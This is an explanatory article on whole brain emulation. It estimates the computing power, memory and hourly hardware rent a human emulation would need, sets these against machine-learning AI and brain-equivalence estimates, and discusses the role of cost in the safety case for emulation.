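# The cost and economic competitiveness of whole brain emulation compared with machine-learning AI

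## What is a whole brain emulation, and what would it compete with?

A whole brain emulation (or emulation) is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and for the same internal reasons. Nobody has yet made one of a human or any other mammal. The standard reference is still *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

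Neuroscientists want emulations as a research tool, and some people hope to live on as emulations after their bodies die. Emulations are also of economic interest because an emulated person would be software that could do a person's work, that its operator could copy, and that would start out with a person's values. Whether anyone would put emulations to work depends partly on how their cost compares with that of living people and of machine-learning AI, whose abilities come from training on data rather than from copying a brain.

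### From a brain to a running model

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. Each one receives input from many others at junctions called synapses, some of which make it more likely to fire and some less. When the combined input pushes the neuron's voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels to the neuron's synapses with other neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to the LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026). Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and over days to weeks new ones form and old ones disappear. Lasting change of this kind is called plasticity, and it underlies learning and memory.

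Making an emulation takes three steps. The first is to scan the brain. Current methods require a dead brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections finely enough to show single synapses. Software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

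A connectome is a static map, so the second step is to add update rules, which specify how neurons and synapses respond and change over time. The leaky integrate-and-fire rule, one of the simplest in common use, tracks only each neuron's voltage. At every time step, the program moves the voltage slightly towards its resting value, then adds any input that has arrived through the synapses. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the program registers a spike, resets the voltage and passes input to every neuron downstream. More elaborate rules model the ion channels in separate compartments of each cell, and further rules are needed for plasticity. Images of dead tissue do not supply all the values these rules need, so researchers also record activity in living brains and adjust the model until it matches (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

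The third step is to run the model. A computer repeatedly applies the rules to every neuron and synapse, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out the movements.

Whole brain emulation is appealing partly because nobody would have to work out how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules governing them, should be enough to produce intelligent behaviour. They concede that the builders would need some functional understanding, if only to know which data to collect.

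Fruit fly models show how far emulation has got. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, that used the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting activity resembled recordings from living flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced single acts of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not learn. A newer fly model, which the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026, walks and grooms in a simulated body but still has no plasticity and forms no memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). That is tolerable in a fly demonstration but would disable an emulated office worker; djbinder expects a human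 emulation with frozen synapses to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

### Simulation and emulation

People often use the words "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results as well. They also give a stricter version. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and let I be its input. The system moves from state to state by a rule f and produces an output O through a function g:

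x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if the states of the two systems can also be matched one to one so that F is the same rule as f.

An emulation could not match the original brain exactly, because brains are very probably chaotic and even a tiny initial difference would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original could just as easily have done.

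Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model is limited because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it.

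Richer records would not obviously fix this. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible connections, while a recording of a whole lifetime would contain fewer than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is fewer than two bits per synapse, leaving none to specify which neurons each synapse connects.

The definition doesn't specify how much biological detail counts as "internal causes". Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some scale, perhaps that of the synapse, below which only the overall effect of the chemistry matters. Emulation fails if no such scale exists. If it does exist, its position largely determines the cost, and estimates of the computing power required differ by factors of thousands.

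The kind of emulation needed also depends on its purpose. The 2008 roadmap distinguishes a generic emulation, which behaves and learns as humans do without being anyone in particular, from an individual one, which keeps most of a specific person's memories and skills. A higher level on its scale is an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by performing all the tasks of a normally human job. An employer would want an emulation that can do the job, but someone who wants a trustworthy AI also needs it to preserve the individual, because the trust depends on who was scanned.

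### The rival

The main competitor is the large language model, the kind of machine-learning AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To train one, a developer feeds it a huge amount of text and adjusts its billions of numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Further training makes it better at giving useful answers and completing tasks. The developer then keeps the parameters mostly fixed and runs the model for customers, a stage called inference. The same set of parameters can serve many users at once. Developers measure output in tokens and usually charge by the token. A 2,000-word memo is roughly 3,000 tokens.

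Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping. A language model does not emulate a brain, and this does not make it less useful for work. Its designers can leave out whatever the task does not need, while the makers of an emulation have to keep every part of the brain that might matter. Training and inference are also separate stages for a language model, whereas a brain changes as it works, so a faithful emulation would have to compute its own learning for as long as it ran.

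### What the costs consist of

Both kinds of system run on similar chips, which are limited by their speed, memory and memory bandwidth. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Memory is the amount of data the chip can hold ready for use, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion FLOP/s on the ordinary arithmetic that a brain model requires and has 80 gigabytes of memory.

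A system can run short of any one of these while the others sit idle. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple neuron models of a whole mouse brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single top-end chip can supply, but also one to two terabytes of memory. The largest chip their report considers holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven chips just to fit. The chips then have to exchange spikes, and the links between them become another limit. Schons calls the general problem, in which processors spend most of their time waiting for data, the "memory wall". AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that running an emulation twice as fast takes about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory.

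Economists divide the money into fixed cost, which is paid once to create a system, and marginal cost, which is paid for each further hour of its work. If F is the fixed cost, N the number of hours of work the system ever does and m the marginal cost, then the average cost of an hour is

F/N + m

A billion dollars of fixed cost adds $100 to the cost of each hour if the system works for ten million hours, but only $1 if it works for a billion. Heavy use can make even a large F add almost nothing to the hourly cost, but it doesn't change m.

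Human labour is nearly all marginal cost, because workers are paid for every hour. Machine-learning AI instead has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, while the marginal cost of a piece of good prose or code is heading towards zero. That is fair for a page of text, but less so for long tasks in which a model generates many tokens. An emulation would also have a large fixed cost, for the scan and the update rules. Its marginal cost would be the rent on its hardware, and there is no reason to assume that this would be small.

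### Why cost matters for safety

Some people want emulation as a way to get advanced AI that is safe. The usual argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), one of his reasons is that he expects emulations to inherit human motives and values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a proposal to emulate especially moral people. This alignment advantage is disputed, because human motives include aggression and a taste for power, and an emulated person might not stay the same person in such strange circumstances. But an emulation would only need to be safer than the AI that people would otherwise build.

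Even if emulation is safer, people still have to choose it. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", for what people give up by choosing a safe system over an unsafe one. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* includes money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. It says there is no reason to deploy the unsafe system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax the safe version is useless and alignment is in effect impossible. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, add that a higher tax gives people a stronger incentive to avoid it. Their example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be perfectly safe but would fail because too many people would gain by ignoring it.

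Cannell (2023), in *WBE: The Economic Parity Challenge*, applies this to emulation without qualification, requiring that its total cost be no higher than that of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. That may be too strict. djbinder distinguishes two hopes people have for emulations. One is that they would replace machine-learning AI as the route to very capable systems. Cannell's condition seems about right for this hope, since a replacement has to win most of the market. The other is that a limited number of copies of trusted people would help during a dangerous period, for example by overseeing other AI systems. A government might pay well above the market price for that, though it would still need a reason not to hire the living originals instead.

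A high price could make emulations uncompetitive either during development or once they are built. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether a team that is ahead could carry out each proposal without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger considered only machine-learning proposals, but both tests also suit emulations. Scanning a brain could take too long or cost too much, or there could be no work for the finished emulation.

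Whether an emulation finds work depends on how its work compares in cost per hour and in quality. Cost is measured per human-equivalent hour, the amount of work a competent person does in an hour. An emulation running in real time, at the speed of a living brain, does about one human-equivalent hour of work per hour. A language model doesn't work at a human pace, so its human-equivalent hours are the time a competent person would take to produce the same output. The 3,000-token memo, for example, might count as several hours.

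Quality is harder to measure in a single unit. An emulation would have the skill, judgment and limits of the person it copies, whereas a language model may do far better than a person at one task and worse at the next. An hour of an emulation's work can be worth buying even if it is more expensive, provided the work is better or the buyer needs it to come from a human mind. The number of such buyers would depend on the price difference.

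## How many calculations per second would an emulation need?

Nobody knows how many calculations per second a human emulation would need, because nobody knows how much biological detail it would have to include. The basic sum is simple:

FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part at each time step × time steps per second

A finer model needs more calculations per second. It has more parts, each with more properties to update, and it needs shorter time steps because small things change quickly. Estimates that agree about the brain's anatomy can therefore still differ by factors of millions.

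### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. The table gives their estimates for emulating a human brain in real time. The last two columns are their forecasts of when $1 million would buy enough computing speed, based on price trends for ordinary computers and for supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
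|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules, as in classic AI | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | – | 0.00003 | – | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, states of synapses | 10^18 (inputs give 10^19) | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 (or 10^21) | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
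| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2201 | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | – | – | – | – |

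The memory figures all follow from their inputs, but some of the processing figures do not. At level 4, the inputs are 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per update and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19, but the printed figure is 10^18. Level 5 is ambiguous. It divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, short stretches of cell that each have a single voltage, and allows 1,000 operations "per ms per compartment". Taken literally, that gives 10^21 operations a second. The printed 10^22 requires 1,000 operations per compartment at each of the 10,000 steps in a second.

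The jump from level 5 to level 6 also comes partly from a change in how Sandberg and Bostrom count operations. At level 5 they allow 1,000 operations for each compartment, but from level 6 onwards they allow 1,000 for each chemical in each compartment. Level 6 would need about 10^23 operations per second if it were counted the same way as level 5.

The roadmap's supercomputer dates match its own price formula only for a machine costing $100 million. For a $1 million machine, they should be about seven years later, which moves level 4 from 2019 to 2026 and level 5 from 2033 to 2041. Even the corrected dates look optimistic. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million.

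The choice of level matters much more than any of these slips. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models. Another two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but that mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood what they could leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute probably required level 6 or finer.

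A show of hands among experts in 2007 is weak evidence. The range it supports, levels 4 to 6, spans a factor of a million, from about 10^19 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

### The 2025 count

Zanichelli and colleagues looked more closely at the lower end of this range. They calculated two cases by counting the operations in the equations for each type of neuron and synapse. In both cases, they assumed 86 billion neurons, about 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 time steps a second.

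The simple case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each of which requires between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

The moderate case uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates a neuron's voltage from separate flows of sodium, potassium and leaking charge. The sodium and potassium channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. Each neuron has five compartments, so activity in one branch can differ from activity in the cell body. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which spikes deplete a synapse's pool of resources and the pool recovers over time, so the effect of a spike depends on how recently others arrived.

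In the data behind the moderate case, each neuron takes 345 operations per step and each synapse takes 8:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 345 × 10^4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Synapses account for 98% of it, even though each one takes little computation, because there are about 2,000 per neuron.

The simple case is roughly a hundred times lower. Scaling up the mouse figure of 10^14 FLOP/s by the number of neurons gives about 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain. Even one operation per synapse per step would take 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the lower figure requires a shortcut. The currents from such simple synapses add together, so a program can keep one running total for each neuron. This doesn't work in the moderate case, where each synapse has its own history.

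Adding compartments raises the moderate total slowly at first, because neurons account for only 2% of the operations. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed neurons might need hundreds of compartments, but going from five to 500 would only about triple the total. The roadmap's level 5 assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. At the 2025 estimate's figure for computation per compartment, that many would need about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is close to the lower reading of the roadmap's figure. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the number of compartments, since the computation per compartment is roughly the same in both.

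An appendix to the roadmap appears to contradict this, because it gives only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a Hodgkin-Huxley brain with 10,000 compartments per neuron. That entry counts 1,200 operations per compartment per second, but a compartment needs that many every millisecond, so the corrected figure is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The entry also gives the memory as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, although its inputs come to about 10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range for storage, which makes the uncertainty about memory look far greater than it is.

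#### Where the count could be too high or too low

Most of the synapse updates in the moderate case are unnecessary. Neurons in human recordings typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, so no spike reaches a given synapse at nearly all of the 10,000 steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and calculates all of its recovery since the previous spike at once. If each update takes 100 operations and each synapse receives one spike a second, simulating the synapses would take only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

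Zanichelli and colleagues say that this would cut the total by several orders of magnitude, even if the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still had to run step by step. But by their own numbers, the neurons would still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total could fall by at most a factor of about 50.

A real simulation, however, needed much more computing capacity than an operation count would suggest. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation of 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer with a capacity of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. It took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. That is about 6 million operations of capacity per synapse for each simulated second, compared with 80,000 in the 2025 count. At the same efficiency, a human brain would need a machine of about 10^21 FLOP/s. Newer software and hardware should do better, but an operation count includes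 only the useful arithmetic, not all the capacity someone would have to buy.

Both of the 2025 cases also leave out parts of the biology:

- Long-term plasticity. Neither model can form new memories.
- Neuromodulation. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole populations of neurons respond.
- Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, some of which influence signalling at synapses.

It is unclear how much computation plasticity and neuromodulators would add. Some kinds of plasticity seem to need little. A common rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the relative timing of spikes on its two sides, so a program needs to apply it only when spikes occur. At 100 operations per spike and one spike per second, this rule would add about 0.1% to the moderate total. But a rule that continuously tracked the calcium in every synapse might double the total. Neuromodulators mostly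 act over a tenth of a second or longer, so a program could probably update them less often than voltages.

It may be that no such shortcut captures learning accurately. Long-term memory depends on gene expression and on making new proteins. If an emulation had to simulate that chemistry in every synapse, rather than just its overall effect, the estimate would rise to levels 6 and 7 of the roadmap, which the roadmap puts at 10^25 FLOP/s or more. An emulated worker has to learn, so this may be the most important uncertainty in the estimate.

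Simulating a body and its surroundings would take much less computing than emulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s for a detailed body and several times that for an environment convincing to all the senses.

### Matching what the brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) asks how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software, rather than how much an emulation would need. Carlsmith wrote the report for a funder then called Open Philanthropy, which was trying to forecast AI progress. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods.

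The method he trusts most, the "mechanistic method", also starts from neurons and synapses, but includes only as much detail as seems necessary for good performance. It assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Unlike the 2025 moderate case, this estimate doesn't count any operations for inactive synapses.

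The "functional method" starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up the computing power that job requires to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, whose operations resemble those in computer vision, and estimated about 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives less weight to such estimates. The retina may not be typical of the brain, and nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing, so it's hard to say when a computer has matched it. Some newer models of retinal neurons also imply higher estimates.

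The "limit method" uses physics to set an upper limit on how many operations a brain can perform per second. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the same limit applies to operations. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, though several experts he spoke to were confident in arguments of this kind.

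The "communication method" compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a measure called traversed edges per second, the rate at which a computer can follow links in a large network. Eight supercomputers traversed one to two billion edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain would be equivalent to between 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions this method but does not vet the estimates.

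He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Eric Drexler reached a similar view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by comparing narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. He concluded that machines of around 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 10^15 estimate. Carlsmith says that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually inclined to favor low numbers. He also assumes that memory and communication never slow the processor down, which is rarely true of brain models. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now notes that some of the content may be out of date. His estimate also isn't fully independent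 of the 2025 count, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite him for the claim that a handful of compartments per neuron is often enough.

"Given the right software" is also a large assumption, because someone has to find that software, which for machine-learning AI means training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. An emulation avoids this search by taking its software from a brain, but the resulting program takes more computation to run.

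### Why copying the mechanism costs more

The 2025 moderate case needs about 14,000 times as much computing power as Carlsmith's central figure, and even the simple case needs about 100 times as much. An example from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, helps explain the difference. To reproduce the behaviour of a chip that plays the early video game Pong, a programmer could simulate every transistor in the chip or write a program that plays Pong.

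An example with invented numbers shows how much simulating a video game chip can differ from reproducing only the game. Suppose the chip has 5,000 transistors, and simulating each one takes 100 operations at each of 10 million steps a second. The simulation then needs 5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reproducing the game only requires moving a ball and two bats perhaps 60 times a second, which takes a few thousand operations a second. Both programs put the same picture on the screen, but the transistor simulation needs about a billion times as many operations because it reproduces voltages that make no difference to the game.

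The same could be true of a brain. A Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron uses hundreds of operations per millisecond to calculate the exact shape of a spike. If only the timing of the spike affects the rest of the brain, most of those operations are unnecessary. Some of the brain's circuitry may also exist only because cells have to be built from proteins and kept alive, so a computer doing the same job would not need it.

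Level 6, one of the roadmap's more detailed levels, needs 10^25 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the physical ceiling on the brain's own operations. It can exceed that ceiling because the ceiling applies to the computing a brain does, while a simulation of the brain's chemistry also has to calculate the chemical processes behind that computing.

A weakness of this analogy is that nobody designed the brain to be easy to simplify. Engineers design chips so that small variations in current don't change whether a signal counts as a 0 or a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and it lets a programmer copy only the chip's instructions and memory, not its transistors. People run old console games on modern computers this way, which takes much less computation than simulating the electronics. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting the large eddies means simulating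 the small ones too. The brain might be closer to a chip in some respects and to a turbulent fluid in others.

If the brain does separate neatly at a high level, the gap could be small. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) suggests that computing power may be less of an obstacle than people assume if an emulation only has to work at the level of circuits. The roadmap's level 3, which tracks the average activity of groups of neurons, needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate. But few of the workshop's participants thought such a coarse model would be enough, and averaging over groups would probably lose much of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

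The makers of an emulation can take only shortcuts that preserve the person, and a few hours of competent work wouldn't show whether a shortcut does. They could train networks that need less computation to stand in for parts of the brain, but each replacement would make the result less of an emulation and more of a simulation. An efficient program might need 10^15 FLOP/s to match human abilities, which is a reasonable guess, but an emulation would probably need at least 10^17, so a fair comparison with machine-learning AI shouldn't use the lower figure for both.

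### How small animals could narrow the range

For a small enough brain, computers can simulate much more detail than researchers expect to need. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Emulating its brain would take about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s under the assumptions of the 2025 moderate case, less than a tenth of what one H100 can do. Even simulating the chemistry at level 6 would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, scaled down by the number of synapses, which is within the capacity of the largest supercomputers.

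Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then removing one kind of detail at a time to see when the model's behaviour noticeably changes. If a fly model behaved much the same whether its neurons had fifty compartments or one, there would be less reason to include fifty in a model of a larger brain.

Such a test needs good data about the real animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy for zebrafish larvae, fruit flies and the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers would record an individual animal's brain activity, then map the wiring and molecules of the same brain. Such matched datasets are extremely rare.

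Recording neural activity isn't enough to identify the right model, because very different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Researchers also have to intervene, for which they can use optogenetics. They genetically modify neurons to respond to light, then switch chosen cells on or off and observe how the others respond. A model with the right internal causes should predict the results of interventions that were not used to fit it. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would be impractical, but only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If the other pairs have no important direct effect on each other, testing only the connected pairs reduces the number of interactions to measure by a factor of about 10,000.

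Researchers could also use flies to test whether a model has captured an individual. Genetically identical flies differ in stable ways, such as whether they tend to turn left or right, and these preferences last for days. An emulation of one fly should share that fly's preference, and the model that did so reliably with the least computation would show how much detail is needed to emulate an individual and not just a typical fly. Male flies also learn from being rejected in courtship, so researchers could check whether simple plasticity rules reproduce the memory or whether they have to add the protein chemistry.

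Existing benchmarks are not this demanding. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, gives a model 10 seconds of activity from a zebrafish larva and scores its predictions for the next 30 seconds, across more than 70,000 neurons. But it has only one measurement per second, so it cannot distinguish between models that differ in the timing of individual spikes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists better benchmarks among the projects that could begin with about $100,000. Schons thinks the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

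Some evidence from mammals favours the models that need less computation. Researchers who combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in the mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. If this holds across the brain, an emulation may not need to simulate the molecules that set the strength from moment to moment, though it would still need a rule for how the strength changes with learning.

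A result from flies might not hold in humans. Mammalian neurons are larger and branch in more complicated ways, so compartments that make no difference in a fly might matter in a person. Mice are the natural next step, and detailed models at that scale are becoming possible. Dueweke (2025) describes a biophysically realistic simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers could use models of this size to test whether the shortcuts that work in a fly still work in a mammal, but they would have to do so without recordings from every neuron, which no existing method can provide in a mouse.

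## How much hardware would one emulation occupy, and how fast could it run?

djbinder estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, described a similar scale in May 2026, when it said that emulating a human brain would need something like an entire data centre.

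The calculation is in an appendix to djbinder's LessWrong essay. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendices, and djbinder calls the estimates in them rough. The appendix includes the working, and most of the arithmetic is correct. But the result depends on deleting many of the brain's synapses and on sending spikes quickly between thousands of chips, and nobody has tested either at this scale.

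### From operations to chips

djbinder starts with the moderate case from Zanichelli and colleagues, which needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and leaves out long-term plasticity. Adding plasticity roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It also doubles the data for each synapse from 16 bytes to 32, because the program has to keep track of how recent activity is changing the synapse. For 170 trillion synapses, that is about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes.

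A program that updated every synapse at every time step would spend most of its time moving data. Even without plasticity, reading 16 bytes per synapse 10,000 times a second comes to 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. One H100 can move about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so moving the data would take nine million chips, compared with 209,000 for the arithmetic alone. Reusing data that is already close to the processor might reduce the nine million tenfold, to 900,000.

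Event-driven simulation avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Each update takes about 100 operations, about 75 of which calculate how far the synapse's three variables have decayed since the last spike. At one spike a second, a synapse therefore needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

The simulation as a whole speeds up by at most about 44 times, rather than 800, because the program still has to update the neurons at every step. Memory access also becomes less efficient. When a neuron fires, the program has to find about 2,000 synapses scattered across memory, which GPUs such as the H100 do badly. In one benchmark, this cut the advantage of using a GPU by a factor of about three. Many of the spikes also have to travel to other chips. djbinder allows for an overall saving of 10 to 50 times, with 25 as the central figure.

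Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones roughly doubles an H100's speed, to 130 trillion operations a second, and reduces the memory needed by about a third, to 3.5 petabytes. The central case then needs about 9,000 chips for the arithmetic and about 44,000 to hold the data, at 80 gigabytes per chip. The appendix gives 5,000 for the arithmetic, but it counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice.

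Memory capacity is now the limit. A synapse that receives no spikes needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store its strength because a spike could arrive at any moment. To reduce the memory further, djbinder's central and optimistic cases prune (delete) some of the weakest synapses.

| djbinder's case | Saving from event-driven simulation | Pruning | Memory (petabytes) | H100-equivalents | Rent per hour |
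|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50 times | Aggressive | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Central | 25 times | Moderate | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Pessimistic | 10 times | None | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 |

These chip counts are rounded down. Two petabytes would actually fill 25,000 H100s.

The world has enough chips to run some emulations of this size, but not a large population of them. djbinder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, which would be enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips ran nothing else, or 20 if emulations used 1% of them.

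### Where the estimate is weakest

The central figure of $40,000 an hour depends on pruning weak synapses. Synapses vary greatly in strength, and djbinder suggests that deleting the weakest 50% to 90% might reduce the memory needed by a factor of 2 to 10. But no one has validated this in a biophysical brain simulation. Without pruning, the central case would need as much memory as the pessimistic one.

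Pruning is also risky when the goal is to copy a particular person, because weak synapses might hold some of that person's memories or be the ones that later learning would have strengthened.

An emulation could plausibly need more memory than even the pessimistic case assumes. The variables that track learning change by tiny amounts, which 16-bit numbers may be too coarse to record. Storing those variables at 32 bits would raise the total to about 4.5 petabytes, the memory of about 56,000 H100s. None of the cases sets aside memory for queues of spikes or the simulated body.

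Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about the hardware. They compare their estimates with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which they credit with more than 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, their moderate case would use only about a seventh of the cluster. But H100s reach that speed only with their tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Language models consist largely of such multiplications, but djbinder says that brain simulations cannot use tensor cores because the simulated connections are sparse and irregular. Without tensor cores, Colossus supplies about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, half of what the moderate case needs.

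djbinder is probably right about this, at least for the synapses, which account for nearly all the operations in the moderate case. A programmer could write the brain's connections as one enormous grid of numbers and give that to the tensor cores, but a neuron connects to only a few thousand of the 86 billion others, so almost every number in the grid would be zero.

### What newer chips would change

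If memory is the limit, chips with more memory should make emulation cheaper. Nvidia's B300, one of the main AI chips of 2026, has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100. But it does ordinary arithmetic at only about 75 trillion FLOP/s, compared with the H100's 67 trillion, because most of the improvement has gone into the tensor cores.

The table below is this reference's own calculation, applying djbinder's three cases to the B300. It assumes a rent of $5 per chip-hour, though real prices vary a lot between providers and contracts. The rent is based on the larger chip count in each case.

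| Case | B300s needed to hold the data | B300s needed for the arithmetic | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 3,500 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| Central | 7,000 | 8,000 | $40,000 |
| Pessimistic | 12,000 | 20,000 | $100,000 |

An emulation would need far fewer of the newer chips, but the rent would hardly fall, because arithmetic rather than memory would again determine how many chips it needs. The arithmetic column may be too high, since djbinder's own count of operations suggests a saving closer to 40 times than 25 before plasticity. If so, memory would remain the limit and the central case would cost about $35,000 an hour. Chip makers design for language models, and an emulation would benefit little from the circuits that make new chips so much better at running those models.

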